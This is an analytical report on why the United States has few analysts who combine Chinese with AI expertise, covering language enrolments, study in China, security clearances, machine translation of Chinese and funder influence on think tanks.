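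Relations with China probably explain only part of the decline in Chinese enrolments, because enrolments in other languages fell too. Between 2009 and 2021, they fell by almost 25% in Chinese, 32% in Spanish, 37% in French and 44% in German (The Conversation). Japanese lost only 9%, so a difficult writing system does not seem to be what puts students off. Across all languages, enrolments fell by 16.6% between 2016 and 2021, about twice the percentage fall in total student numbers (Inside Higher Ed).

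Advanced teaching may have held up better than total enrolments. In the 2021 survey, 105 fewer institutions reported any Chinese enrolments, but 54 offered the language at graduate level, two more than in 2009, according to Pinyin.info's *US postsecondary enrollments in Chinese trending down*. Students who already read Chinese well and want to specialise can still find a course. The bigger loss is among beginners, some of whom would have gone on to specialise.

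The MLA counts course enrollments, so a student who takes two Chinese courses counts twice, and a beginner counts the same as someone reading State Council directives. People who speak Chinese at home and never take a class are not counted. The 2021 figures cover 2,455 colleges and universities, according to the MLA's *Enrollments in Languages Other Than English in United States Institutions*. They date from the middle of the pandemic, and the MLA did not plan to start collecting the next set until autumn 2024.

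### Americans studying in mainland China

Most figures for Americans in China come from Open Doors, an annual survey by the Institute of International Education, a US non-profit. The numbers below are from the survey's *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026) and the matching sheet for Taiwan.

| Academic year | Americans in mainland China | Americans in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 11,613 | 857 |
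| 2018/19 | 11,639 | 1,270 |
| 2019/20 | 2,481 | 451 |
| 2020/21 | 382 | 100 |
| 2021/22 | 211 | 468 |
| 2022/23 | 469 | 1,685 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 | 1,849 |

The survey covers US citizens and permanent residents who receive credit from their home university (Martel 2024, *U.S. Student Mobility Trends to China*). It leaves out Americans who take a whole degree in China and those who go after graduating, two groups especially likely to learn the language well.

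The usual 2026 figure for American students in mainland China, fewer than 2,000, comes from *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), which the US-China Education Trust (USCET), a non-profit in Washington, published in March. The figure seems to rest on the Open Doors count for 2023/24, not on a new one. The number of students almost quadrupled that year, so the true figure could be higher by now. The Institute of International Education announced its next results in November 2026. Its press release, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026), reported a record number of Americans in Taiwan in 2024/25 but gave no figure for mainland China.

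Writers also disagree about the peak in the number of Americans studying in China. The 2019 figure of 11,000 was already a decline from the 14,887 that Martel gives for 2011/12. In *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow's China Experts* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026), USCET's director, Rosie Levine, and the China specialist Rush Doshi say the decline started from fifteen thousand "a decade ago". That fits 2011/12 much better than 2016/17, when there were 11,910.

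In *U.S. Students in China*, Belyavina (2013) counted still more Americans, at least 26,686 in 2011, by including Hong Kong, Macau and activities that earned no credit. More than 4,000 of them were on study tours, which often required no Chinese. Nearly 2,200 were taking full degrees, and at least 1,500 were on language courses that Open Doors had missed. Even this was probably an undercount, because only a third of the universities she surveyed replied. Of those that replied, 92% expected the numbers to rise over the next five years.

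Few of the students in these counts stay long enough to learn to read Chinese well. Among all Americans studying abroad in 2023/24, 2.4% stayed for a full year and 35.5% for a semester or one or two academic quarters, according to Open Doors' *Fast Facts* (2025). If the same shares applied in mainland China, about 42 of the 1,749 students there stayed for a year and about 620 for a semester or so. Few American students now go to China, and fewer stay as long as Peter Boehm, a student from Michigan who began Mandarin at school and spent five months at Capital Normal University in Beijing in 2026 (*Fewer US students are studying in China* (2026)).

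### Why the numbers have not recovered

The pandemic caused the collapse in the number of Americans studying in mainland China. China barred most foreigners in March 2020 and did not resume issuing all types of visa until March 2023. But the pandemic cannot explain why the recovery has been so weak. By 2023/24, the total number of Americans studying abroad was back to 86% of its 2018/19 level, while the number in mainland China was at only 15% of its 2018/19 level.

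Meanwhile, the federal government closed the programmes that paid for the most serious study. President Trump ended Fulbright exchanges with mainland China and Hong Kong in July 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. Levine and Doshi, in their Council on Foreign Relations article, also mention the risk that China might detain participants. The Boren Awards, which pay for language study in return for government service, stopped funding study in the mainland during the pandemic and have not resumed. The Critical Language Scholarship and a State Department programme for school pupils did the same. USCET adds that the Chinese government offers its own grants, but that many Americans understandably do not want them.

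These programmes were small. Belyavina found 78 Fulbright researchers in China in 2011, out of more than 26,000 Americans, so restarting the programmes would replace only a small part of the ten thousand missing students. The programmes matter because they paid for long stays by people who intended to become specialists.

In 2025 the US Department of Education stopped its grants for area studies, which combine a region's language, history and politics, and laid off the staff who ran the programmes. The grants, made under Title VI of the Higher Education Act, had supported university centres for each world region and fellowships for students learning the regions' languages. Levine and Doshi say that the cuts "gutted" a system dating from the 1950s. Only part of the money had gone to Chinese, because Title VI covered every region, but the loss affects the universities most likely to teach Chinese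 beyond the first two years.

State governments have added restrictions too. A 2023 Florida law, for example, bars public universities from making agreements with institutions in China and six other countries without approval from the state's university board. USCET found that such laws had led public universities to cancel study trips and ban orders of books and datasets from China. The purchasing bans affect everyone who relies on a university's library, and are harder to make up for than a cancelled trip.

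Many private universities have also left mainland China. Some moved their Chinese programmes to Taiwan or never reopened them after the pandemic. Others have applied rules meant to protect sensitive laboratory research to every subject, including history and politics. In August 2026 the University of North Carolina, a public institution, closed its study-abroad programme in China. Levine and Doshi blame unclear new federal restrictions, which had made some universities think even undergraduate exchanges were too risky.

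According to Chen, China has also tightened its controls on visiting scholars and made visas harder to get. The US government considers two American academics who travelled to China for work to be wrongfully detained, and announced its decision on one of them, Min Zin, in August 2026. Universities and officials told USCET that such incidents remain extremely rare, but deans still have to consider the worst case when deciding whether to send undergraduates to Beijing, and so do parents.

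Cautious universities and worried parents probably account for most of the fall in undergraduates taking short courses. The end of Fulbright and Boren funding and the loss of access to archives mainly affect the much smaller number of people who might have become experts.

### Fear of losing a security clearance

Students also widely believe that time in China will prevent them from getting a security clearance, according to USCET's working group, which talked to more than 50 organisations and individuals. Government agencies told the group that good candidates were put off because they doubted they would qualify or expected a longer wait. Helen Toner gave 80,000 Hours readers a similar warning.

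This is good evidence that students are afraid, but it does not show how often the government turns them down. The working group consulted the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence but published no refusal rates or waiting times. There seems to be no public comparison of applicants who studied in China with similar applicants who did not. The Defense Department publishes anonymized rulings on contractors who contest a refusal, but these leave out everyone the government approved without a dispute.

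The written rules do not bar people who have studied in China from getting a security clearance. Under the guidelines that federal agencies have used since 2017, officials weigh an applicant's foreign relatives, friends and financial interests, along with the country involved, and then judge the person as a whole. A student who spent a summer in Shanghai and kept no contacts there should have little to explain, but someone who lived in Beijing for three years and married a Chinese citizen will have much more, and investigators may need months to check it.

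Investigators have some reason to ask, because Chinese intelligence officers have approached Americans in China and, in a few documented cases, recruited them. USCET itself wants universities to warn students about this.

Even a low refusal rate would not prove the fear harmless, because the rate excludes people who never apply. The fear could be depriving agencies of many more linguists than the refusals are. If so, clearer advice on which activities cause problems would be an inexpensive remedy.

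### Chinese-born and heritage speakers

About 1% of Americans, or roughly three million people, speak Mandarin, Cantonese or another Chinese language at home, according to census estimates quoted by Pew Research Center (2026). That is about seventy times the number of university enrolments in Chinese. Many of them are heritage speakers, who grew up with the language in an English-speaking country and may not be able to read a ministry's directive. Jeffrey Ding, for example, who left Shanghai as a small child, took a degree in Chinese before he began to translate AI articles.

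People who went to school in China have no such difficulty. In 2025/26 there were 254,458 Chinese students in the United States, including 114,043 at graduate level and 61,545 who had finished their courses and were working temporarily on student visas (Childs). According to Huxiu's *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026), which analyses the same Open Doors survey, the share in business has dropped from 29% to 10.7%, while the share in mathematics and computing has risen to 23.3%. That is about 59,000 people, more than thirty times the number of Americans the survey found studying any subject in mainland China.

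The number of Chinese students in the United States has also fallen, by almost a third from 372,532 in 2019/20, and Huxiu found that the number of undergraduates had halved from its peak. The fall in undergraduates will leave fewer Chinese-born people who know American institutions well enough to write for American officials.

The US government can directly hire few of the Chinese students already in the country. A 1995 executive order restricts security clearances to citizens, with rare, limited exceptions for foreigners with special expertise. Most civil-service jobs also require citizenship. An immigrant normally needs five years as a permanent resident before applying for citizenship, and time on a student visa does not count. A Chinese graduate in machine learning could therefore easily wait a decade before becoming eligible for an intelligence job.

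Naturalised Americans and the American-born children of Chinese immigrants can still face obstacles to clearance, because they often have parents, grandparents or cousins in China and officials have to consider whether Beijing could put pressure on the applicant through these relatives. The Tony Blair Institute criticised British vetting on similar grounds. The risk to relatives is real, but the people with the best Chinese are also the most likely to have family in China, so a strict reading of the rules excludes more good linguists than average ones.

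Think tanks, newsletters and companies can hire foreigners if they are willing to arrange visas, but some of their jobs require a security clearance, as RAND's 2023 opening for a China researcher did. A Chinese citizen may hesitate to publish criticism of the Communist Party while their parents live in China. People with technical training who read Chinese would still need to learn how the party-state works.

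### How many graduates combine Chinese with AI?

Nobody seems to count the graduates who both know AI and read Chinese. The estimate below combines published figures with guesses to show which group is largest. "Know AI" means having studied machine learning in depth, and "read Chinese" means reading at level 3 or above.

| Group | Starting figure | Assumptions | Graduates a year |
|---|---|---|---|
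| Americans who learned Chinese at university | 45,000 enrolments in Chinese in 2021 | Each year, graduates who read Chinese equal 2% of enrolments; 5% of them have a computing degree; half of those know AI | About 23 |
| US citizens from Chinese-speaking homes | About 110,000 bachelor's degrees in computing a year | 2% go to this group; 10% of the group read Chinese; half of those know AI | About 110 |
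| Chinese citizens at US universities | 193,000 students in 2025/26, without those already working | 23.3% study mathematics or computing, as among all Chinese students; a third finish each year; all read Chinese; half know AI | About 7,500 |

The 2% for university learners is probably too high, because they have so few class hours. The 5% is roughly the share of American bachelor's degrees that are in computing. The 2% in the middle row is double the share of Americans who speak Chinese at home, on the guess that their children choose computing more often than others. The other percentages are based on less evidence. The first two groups overlap a little, because some heritage speakers take Chinese courses.

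Together, these two groups come to about 130 graduates a year. The true total would be about 17 if all three guesses in each row were double the correct values, and over 1,000 if they were all half the correct values. Even if only a sixth of the Chinese students finished each year and only a quarter of those knew AI, almost 1,900 would remain, still more than the higher total.

The ranking is therefore more reliable than the numbers. The United States has enough people who can read Chinese and understand AI, but very few are US citizens. Few people in any group will want to be analysts, because technology companies pay so much better. Schneider estimated in 2022 that there were about 25 junior openings for China analysts across all subjects, not just AI. Almost a fifth of the 130 would have to choose this career to fill them.

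### The working group's proposals

David Lampton, a professor emeritus at Johns Hopkins University, led USCET's eight-member working group. Its members included Dennis Wilder, the former CIA analyst, and Mark Lambert, who coordinated the State Department's China policy until January 2025. The group predicted that within a decade, as today's specialists retire, there would be a critical shortage of experts with experience inside China.

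The group made eight recommendations in USCET's report:

- Senior US officials should say publicly that the country needs experts on contemporary China.
- Agencies should state that study in China does not disqualify applicants, and explain which activities may raise concerns.
- Americans should press Chinese officials and universities to admit researchers in the social sciences and humanities.
- Universities and officials should prepare students for travel to China, including for approaches by intelligence officers.
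- Research security rules should be looser for the humanities and social sciences than for sensitive technology.
- American academic centres in China should host more scholars, including some from other universities.
- The two governments should hold regular talks on education.
- Washington should restore its suspended programmes and create a new fellowship for serious scholars.

The proposal on clearances is the easiest to carry out because it needs neither Beijing's agreement nor much money. The fellowship would do more to produce experts, but the group did not say how many people it should support or what it would cost. The US Embassy in Beijing paid for the work, and several members have spent their careers in academic exchanges, so their support for more exchanges is to be expected. Their case is still consistent with the enrolment and travel figures.

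The group chose to cover only the social sciences and humanities, so its plan could produce more people who understand how the party-state works but would do little to teach them machine learning. Looser rules for historians would also not help computer scientists visit Chinese laboratories.

### Taiwan as a substitute

Critics of travel to the mainland argue that Americans can learn Mandarin in Taiwan without the surveillance or the risk of detention. In December 2025 the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a human-rights body run by legislators, called for more Mandarin immersion programmes in American schools and universities. It named the US-Taiwan Education Initiative of 2020 as a model, according to The Star's *US commission wants more Mandarin language courses*. A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would bar public schools from accepting money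 from, or signing contracts with, the Chinese government or its affiliates. Some schools have relied on such partnerships for teachers and materials, so the bill would make it harder to expand Mandarin teaching unless Taiwan or the US government replaced that support.

Taiwan has not yet made up for the fall in American students on the mainland. It had 579 more in 2023/24 than in 2018/19, while the mainland had 9,890 fewer. Taiwan's record in 2024/25 must have narrowed the gap a little. Americans who learn Chinese in Taiwan also have to get used to the mainland's simplified characters and official vocabulary, but that takes far less time than learning the language.

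Both USCET and the Council on Foreign Relations article praise Taiwan's courses but say they cannot replace direct experience of the mainland's society and economy. Levine and Doshi cite Derk Bodde, the first Fulbright fellow in China, who went to Beijing in 1948 to translate philosophy. He saw the Communist takeover and wrote a first-hand account that became valuable when the country closed to most foreigners.

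How much this matters depends on the work. An analyst who compares AI regulations or reads job adverts can learn enough Chinese in Taipei. Dennis Wilder himself studied Mandarin in Hong Kong, well before he became the CIA's deputy assistant director for East Asia. But Taiwan is a poor substitute for the mainland when an analyst needs to know whether local officials enforce an AI rule, or how engineers at a state-backed laboratory talk about their work, because people seldom write such things down. Even on the mainland, a foreigner may not get honest answers.

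### The September 2026 summit

Levine and Doshi published their article on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington. They wanted the two presidents to endorse programmes such as Fulbright and Boren by name. They argued that Xi's public support would signal to China's security services that they should leave the participants alone. They cited the precedent of the International Research and Exchanges Board, which sent American scholars to the Soviet Union from 1968 under a formal arrangement between the two sides.

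A named programme would probably be safer than an informal visit, because detaining one of its members would embarrass Xi. But an implicit promise is weak protection when Chinese security officials have wide powers, and it would not cover students who came by other routes.

It is unclear whether the two presidents discussed study programmes. If they did agree to restart them and the first students left in the autumn of 2027, beginners would start work in 2029 at the earliest, because reaching level 3 takes about two years of full-time study. By then, machine translation may have changed what employers want from them.

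## Machine translation and the need for Chinese readers, 2023 to 2026

Language models can now translate most Chinese documents into readable English. A team that studies Chinese AI therefore needs fewer people who read Chinese, but it still needs at least one to choose the documents, judge who wrote them and notice when a fluent translation is wrong.

### How well models translate Chinese

Ordinary translation tests have become too easy to distinguish between good systems. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent built a harder one, *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), with 10,000 pairs of Chinese and English passages from 12 fields, including law, military affairs, and science and technology. They used a language model to pick out passages that were difficult and full of specialised terms. Bilingual annotators checked 600 of the pairs and judged the reference translation adequate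 in 95% of those.

An OpenAI model then scored the output of 22 systems from 0 to 100. GPT-5.5 scored highest on Chinese-to-English translation, with 91.4, while Microsoft Translator scored 77.8. The two systems scored 94.9 and 89.4 on an older, general test, a gap less than half as large.

For *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper about its own translation models, Tencent tested newer models on the same passages in both directions in November 2026. This time it used two sets of judges.

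| Model | Score from DeepSeek and Qwen judges | Score from OpenAI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 92.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.4 | 91.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.9 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| Microsoft Translator | 71.1 | 77.2 |

The gaps between the top five are too small to matter. When ten human annotators scored 651 other translations between Chinese and English, their marks for a single translation typically varied by about 16 points either side of the average. The model judges were far more consistent, but they may favour their own translations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks second in the first column, where it was one of the judges, and fourth in the other. GPT-6.1 Sol scored no higher with the OpenAI judge than GPT-5.5 had in May, so the best models may be close to the highest score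 this test can give.

A translation system can score well overall and still get specialised terms wrong. Li and colleagues counted how often the expected translation of such a term appeared in the output, and even the best system managed less than 65%. The average across all systems was 54% for military texts, 59% for law and 66% for science and technology. This measure is strict because it counts acceptable synonyms as misses, but an analyst who tracks official phrases needs each one translated the same way every time. The organisers of WMT (2026), an annual machine-translation contest, also consider the translation of scientific and legal texts far from solved, especially when terms must stay consistent throughout a document.

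A test on a policy text had a similar result. *A BLEU-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT's Chinese-to-English Translation*, published by He and Ghassemiazghandi in December 2025, used 100 passages from the 2023 Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of policy. Three experienced translators gave ChatGPT's English an average of 5.53 out of 6 for fluency but only 4.43 for cultural and ideological accuracy, partly because it used generic words for specific political terms. Newer models may do better, but a translation that is more fluent than accurate is still dangerous, because a reader without Chinese can judge only its fluency.

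The study also shows why official translations are poor references for scoring machine translation. The Chinese text of the work report includes the party's earlier demand that the epidemic "must be held off". The official English version has "responding effectively to Covid-19". China had abandoned its zero-Covid policy three months before the premier delivered the report, so the vaguer wording was convenient. An automatic score that counts words shared with the official version would penalise a more faithful translation.

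### How analysts use the models

Some collections of Chinese documents are too large for people to read. One procurement platform run by the Chinese military posts about 25,000 notices a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Reading one day's notices at ten seconds each would take one person almost 70 hours.

CSET's 2025 study of Chinese military contracts is a well-documented example of how to deal with such a collection. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They worked in five steps:

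1. The researchers compiled a list of Chinese AI terms and used it to find notices that might be relevant.
2. They checked each project's title against longer lists of terms that did or did not suggest AI.
3. Separately, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini judged each notice against a written definition of "AI-related".
4. If the title check and the model agreed, the researchers accepted the answer. If not, a person read the notice and decided.
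5. GPT-4.1 mini extracted the contract's value, the winner and the other bidders, and people checked some of the results by hand.

This used human time efficiently, but it meant nobody routinely reviewed cases in which the title check and the model made the same mistake. The list of AI terms for titles includes words as general as "data", "analysis" and "server", and the definition covers hardware that "may" enable AI, so an order for ordinary servers could pass both tests. McFaul and colleagues described the hand-checking but did not give an error rate or the number of notices checked, so readers cannot tell how often the title check and the model were both wrong.

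The researchers also traced the suppliers' ownership by hand, using company websites and registration records. They credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, which reduced the number of suppliers with at least two contracts from 439 to 338. Human work also has errors. For example, the study reports that notices rose by 16% between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, but its own counts, 1,039 and 1,249, give 20%.

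Smaller organisations use models for first drafts, as Tony Peng does for his weekly digest, and to explore material they could not have read before. In early 2026 an analyst at ChinaTalk tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. It collected about 60 posts and 1,500 comments on Donald Trump's threats to take over Greenland. The analyst largely agreed with its findings and was impressed by how well it interpreted internet slang, but on the first attempt it had analysed only the comments on the most popular post.

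### What someone without Chinese can now do

With machine translation, people who read no Chinese can get the gist of almost any written text within seconds. Finding the right text is harder unless they already know where to look. The ChinaTalk analyst asked Claude Code about rumours surrounding Ma Xingrui, a Politburo member who had missed several important meetings. It ran two searches, both in English, and relied most on *Vision Times*, a newspaper affiliated with the Falun Gong religious movement. It also called Ma a native of Shandong, though he was born in Heilongjiang. Paywalls probably kept it from better sources. Users can tell the agent to search particular Chinese sites, but they have to know which ones.

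Models can help somewhat in judging an author's standing. Given an article from the website of a Tsinghua University think tank, Claude Code identified the author as a student with less authority than the centre's senior fellows. But it mislabelled a post by a blogger with no likes as party propaganda, and cast doubt on the post's true claim that China had refused imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. Someone reading in English could have corrected the first mistake with knowledge of the party-state and the second by following the news.

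Noticing what a document leaves out still mostly takes someone who has read many similar ones. A model can list every phrase that a ministry dropped from last year's plan if someone supplies both versions and thinks to ask. An English reader could learn what to expect by reading translations for years, but inconsistent terms would make it hard to tell changes in the Chinese text from changes in the translation.

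Interviews are possible when the Chinese researcher speaks English, and translation software can handle prepared questions. The software is probably much less useful for informal conversations in which people hint at things they would not write down.

Catching the model's errors is the hardest task. Comparing several models' translations exposes random errors, such as when Hy-MT3's predecessor translated the name Xia Yuyu as "summer rains". It also makes sense to use models from different countries, because Kimi and DeepSeek lead Tencent's test but US government testers found an earlier Kimi model heavily censored in Chinese. Comparison fails when every translation contains the same error. Even specialists can blur a distinction. McFaul and colleagues translate three Chinese search terms as "human in the loop", but one of them, *ren zai huilu shang*, literally means "human on the loop". In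 American military usage, a human in the loop has to approve an attack, while a human on the loop supervises and can stop it. The translation didn't affect their search because they used the Chinese terms.

### Fusion or integration?

The Chinese phrase *junmin ronghe* (军民融合) has two common English translations, and neither is a mistake. *Junmin* means "military and civilian" and *ronghe* means "merge" or "fuse". CSET and the US government call the policy "military-civil fusion", while China translated it as "civil-military integration" in its 2015 defence white paper. "Fusion" is closer to the Chinese and sounds more alarming than "integration", a more ordinary term that Americans have also used for their own armed forces' dealings with civilian industry.

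McFaul and colleagues use "civil-military integration" for an older policy, *junmin jiehe* (军民结合), which Deng Xiaoping introduced in 1978. Deng wanted military factories to produce civilian goods and help the economy. Under Xi Jinping's policy, the civilian side also helps the armed forces. Someone who sees only the English term may not know which policy it refers to, but the policies' Chinese names differ by one character.

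An English reader who suspects a problem can ask a model for the original characters, but knowing them is not enough to follow the policy today. McFaul and colleagues note that Beijing has used *junmin ronghe* less often in public in recent years, although its goals seem unchanged. Anyone who counted the phrase in new documents, in either language, might conclude that the policy was fading. An experienced reader would look for the same goals under other names, such as the "integrated national strategic system" that the policy is meant to create.

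### Does every analyst still need Mandarin?

The best argument against requiring Mandarin is the time it takes to learn. A student could instead spend the 2,200 class hours needed for professional proficiency studying machine learning and the party-state. An engineer with a good translation model will probably understand a Chinese laboratory's work better than a linguist who has never trained a model. Some of the field's worst misjudgements also had little to do with language. The State Council's list of China's weaknesses in AI and DeepSeek's explanation of its training costs were available in English, but people misread or ignored them. A team could also send every doubtful passage to one excellent reader of Chinese.

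The best argument against relying on machine translation is that its serious errors may not look doubtful. "Civil-military integration" is good English, so a reader sees no reason to check the original. Analysts who depend on translation also depend on whatever their searches turn up. Many specialists came to understand the party-state by reading thousands of Chinese documents, so a student who skips the language may also struggle to learn the politics.

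Governments that stop training linguists would also find it hard to start again quickly. Military planners who are short of linguists may welcome AI, according to *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026), an article from the American foreign-policy think tank FPRI. The article describes how Britain had to improvise language courses during the Second World War, when its armed forces suddenly realised how few Japanese and German speakers they had.

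The reply is convincing for research on what the Chinese state intends, but much weaker for research on models and chips. Nobody seems to have tested it by giving the same questions to analysts with and without Chinese, letting both groups use the best models, and having specialists mark the answers blind. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to hire some analysts who read no Chinese but keep a strong reader of Chinese on any team that makes claims about the state's intent.

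### Who can publish on Chinese AI

Machine translation lets people with little background publish on Chinese AI. Some will do it well, especially if they have help. Nick Corvino, who later estimated China's computing power for ChinaTalk, thought he had missed his chance at technology journalism after college. A fellowship placed him at ChinaTalk for a year, and he recommended it to others without a traditional background in reporting or AI. It gave him training and colleagues who read each other's work, which most newcomers using chatbots do not have.

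The ChinaTalk analyst took less than half an hour to set up the tool for searching Xiaohongshu. Someone who knew nothing about China could do the same and present 1,500 comments as Chinese public opinion. The analyst could tell that ordinary commenters probably knew less about Arctic politics than Claude Code's summary implied. In a comment on the article, one reader predicted "very bad outcomes" if government intelligence analysts with less expertise relied on such tools.

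Wider access to machine translation also makes published work easier to check. Anyone can now run a quoted Chinese passage through several models, provided the author supplies the original.

Translation has also been a way into the profession. Jeffrey Ding learned much of what he knew about Chinese AI by translating articles for his colleagues. If employers now give that work to a model, junior analysts will get less practice at close reading, and in ten years fewer people may be able to spot the model's errors.

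## How funders and policymakers affect questions and conclusions

Analysts who read the same Chinese text can disagree about what it means, and critics often blame their funders. Funders can affect published analysis through selection, by choosing people who already hold a view, or through influence, by changing what people conclude. Either can leave officials with a one-sided picture. A wider range of funders would help against selection, but limiting influence requires rules that keep donors away from drafts.

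Nearly all the documented cases that bear on Chinese AI show selection by funders, or show that funding affected how much research got done. Influence is hard to prove because an investigator has to know what an analyst thought before the money arrived, or compare two versions of a text. The Human Rights Foundation's *A Known Unknown* describes a possible case involving Saudi Arabia. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in a statement that the US government "take additional steps to reassess" its relationship with Riyadh, which is much milder than calling for specific punishments. The United Arab Emirates, a Saudi partner, was one of the think tank's top donors. The foundation left open whether the donations affected the statement, writing "coincidentally or not". No similar change to a report on Chinese AI seems to have come to light.

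### Topics and deadlines

When Open Philanthropy launched CSET in 2019, it chose a director, Jason Matheny, who was likely to share its doubts about the pursuit of technological superiority. It openly described him as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and thought he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. It also expected his founding team to give "safety-conscious" advice.

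CSET's best-known early research, however, was about where the United States could slow China's chip industry, so the funder's doubts did not determine what the centre studied or concluded.

Funders can also leave the choice of topic to the people they select. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to divide its October 2023 gift to RAND, and he put part of it into a new centre for China studies. In Australia, by contrast, US government grants paid specifically for ASPI's work on China, and the institute suspended some of that work when Washington paused the funding. The pause shows that the amount of research ASPI did depended on the grants, but not that the grants had changed any findings.

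Deadlines can restrict conclusions without anyone intending it. Former intelligence officers told Schneider that classified material greatly improves forecasts for the next one to three months, but that the advantage fades quickly after three to six months. Patient readers of public documents should therefore be most useful on long-term questions, such as what the Chinese state wants from AI. But the agencies keep asking their analysts for quick reports on current events and moving them between posts, so few have time to study such questions. An analyst with two days to answer will probably rely on what colleagues already believe. This influence is weak and comes more from policymakers' demands than from funders' opinions.

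### The 2023 investigations of AI fellows and RAND

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for *Fortune*, described the funder as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

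The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that Open Philanthropy wanted the government to license AI developers, which would protect a few large companies from competition. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation whose founders had worked as consultants to the funder only until they could set up their own legal entity. He denied that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing Horizon's fellows (The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*).

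In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's October executive order on AI (VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*). A RAND spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that the organisation exists to do research and share it with policymakers (DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order*, 2023). Politico later quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called the network of funders and fellows "an epic infiltration" of policy circles (VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*).

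In September 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the matter in a letter to Matheny. He was most concerned with section 4 of the order, which required developers of powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Politico had found that RAND supplied "substantial" drafts of it, while a RAND spokesman mentioned only initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz pointed out that RAND's Jeff Alstott had given a Senate subcommittee six recommendations a few weeks before Biden signed the order, and that the order included all six.

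Cruz's letter is hostile and contains mistakes. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He also listed Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but VentureBeat had reported that he left at the end of 2023.

The match between Alstott's testimony and the order is good evidence that RAND affected policy, but poor evidence that Open Philanthropy affected RAND's advice. Matheny and Alstott had well-known ties to effective altruism, the movement Open Philanthropy also came from, and would probably have favoured such rules anyway. This suggests that Open Philanthropy funded people who already shared its views, which can still have large effects. It paid for fellowships and research by people who worried about catastrophic risks, while those who worried more about racial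 bias or copyright had no funder of comparable size.

### From CSET to the chip controls

China hardly figured in either investigation. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) supplied the link to China, using government records obtained under freedom-of-information law. While working in the White House between March 2021 and June 2022, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

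Moskovitz, whose money paid for most of CSET, was also a major early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep the chip controls. Later that year Moskovitz moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule, that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same hiring law. Saif Khan began studying the weak points of China's chip industry at CSET in 2019, two years before Anthropic's first funding round, so the research cannot have begun as a favour to the company. The Washington Examiner itself conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

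*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an article for the privacy group EPIC, cites another Politico investigation, which found that Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid the salary of Marc Aidinoff while he was an official in the White House science office. It had similar arrangements for some of his colleagues. Schmidt has invested heavily in AI companies. Taxpayers covered Buchanan's wages, whereas here private money supported people who were already making policy. But nobody has shown that Aidinoff or his colleagues gave different advice because of this funding.

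### What think tanks disclose

The broadest data on think-tank funding come from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for less military intervention abroad. Its researchers Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout built a database from think tanks' published donor lists.

| | Top 50 think tanks, 2019 to 2023 | Top 75 think tanks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments | Over $110 million, or about $22 million a year | Over $25 million |
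| Pentagon contractors | Over $34.7 million, or about $7 million a year | $7 million |
| Think tanks that name no donors | 18, or 36% | About 40% |

*This Testimony Is Sponsored by Lockheed Martin* (The Truth International and Sludge, 2025) gives the figures for the earlier period, and *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (Quincy Institute, 2026) gives those for 2024. The yearly amounts barely changed, although the list of think tanks had grown by half. All the amounts are minimums, since a think tank that names no donors adds nothing to the total. Only nine of the original 50 were fully open about their funding. The Atlantic Council received the most foreign money, according to Responsible Statecraft, Quincy's own magazine.

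The Quincy Institute suggested that this money "might explain" why so many think tanks supported the war that the United States launched against Iran in February 2026. It might, but the same pattern would appear if arms companies gave to scholars who already favoured a strong military, which they have good reason to do. The database does not record what those scholars thought before they were funded.

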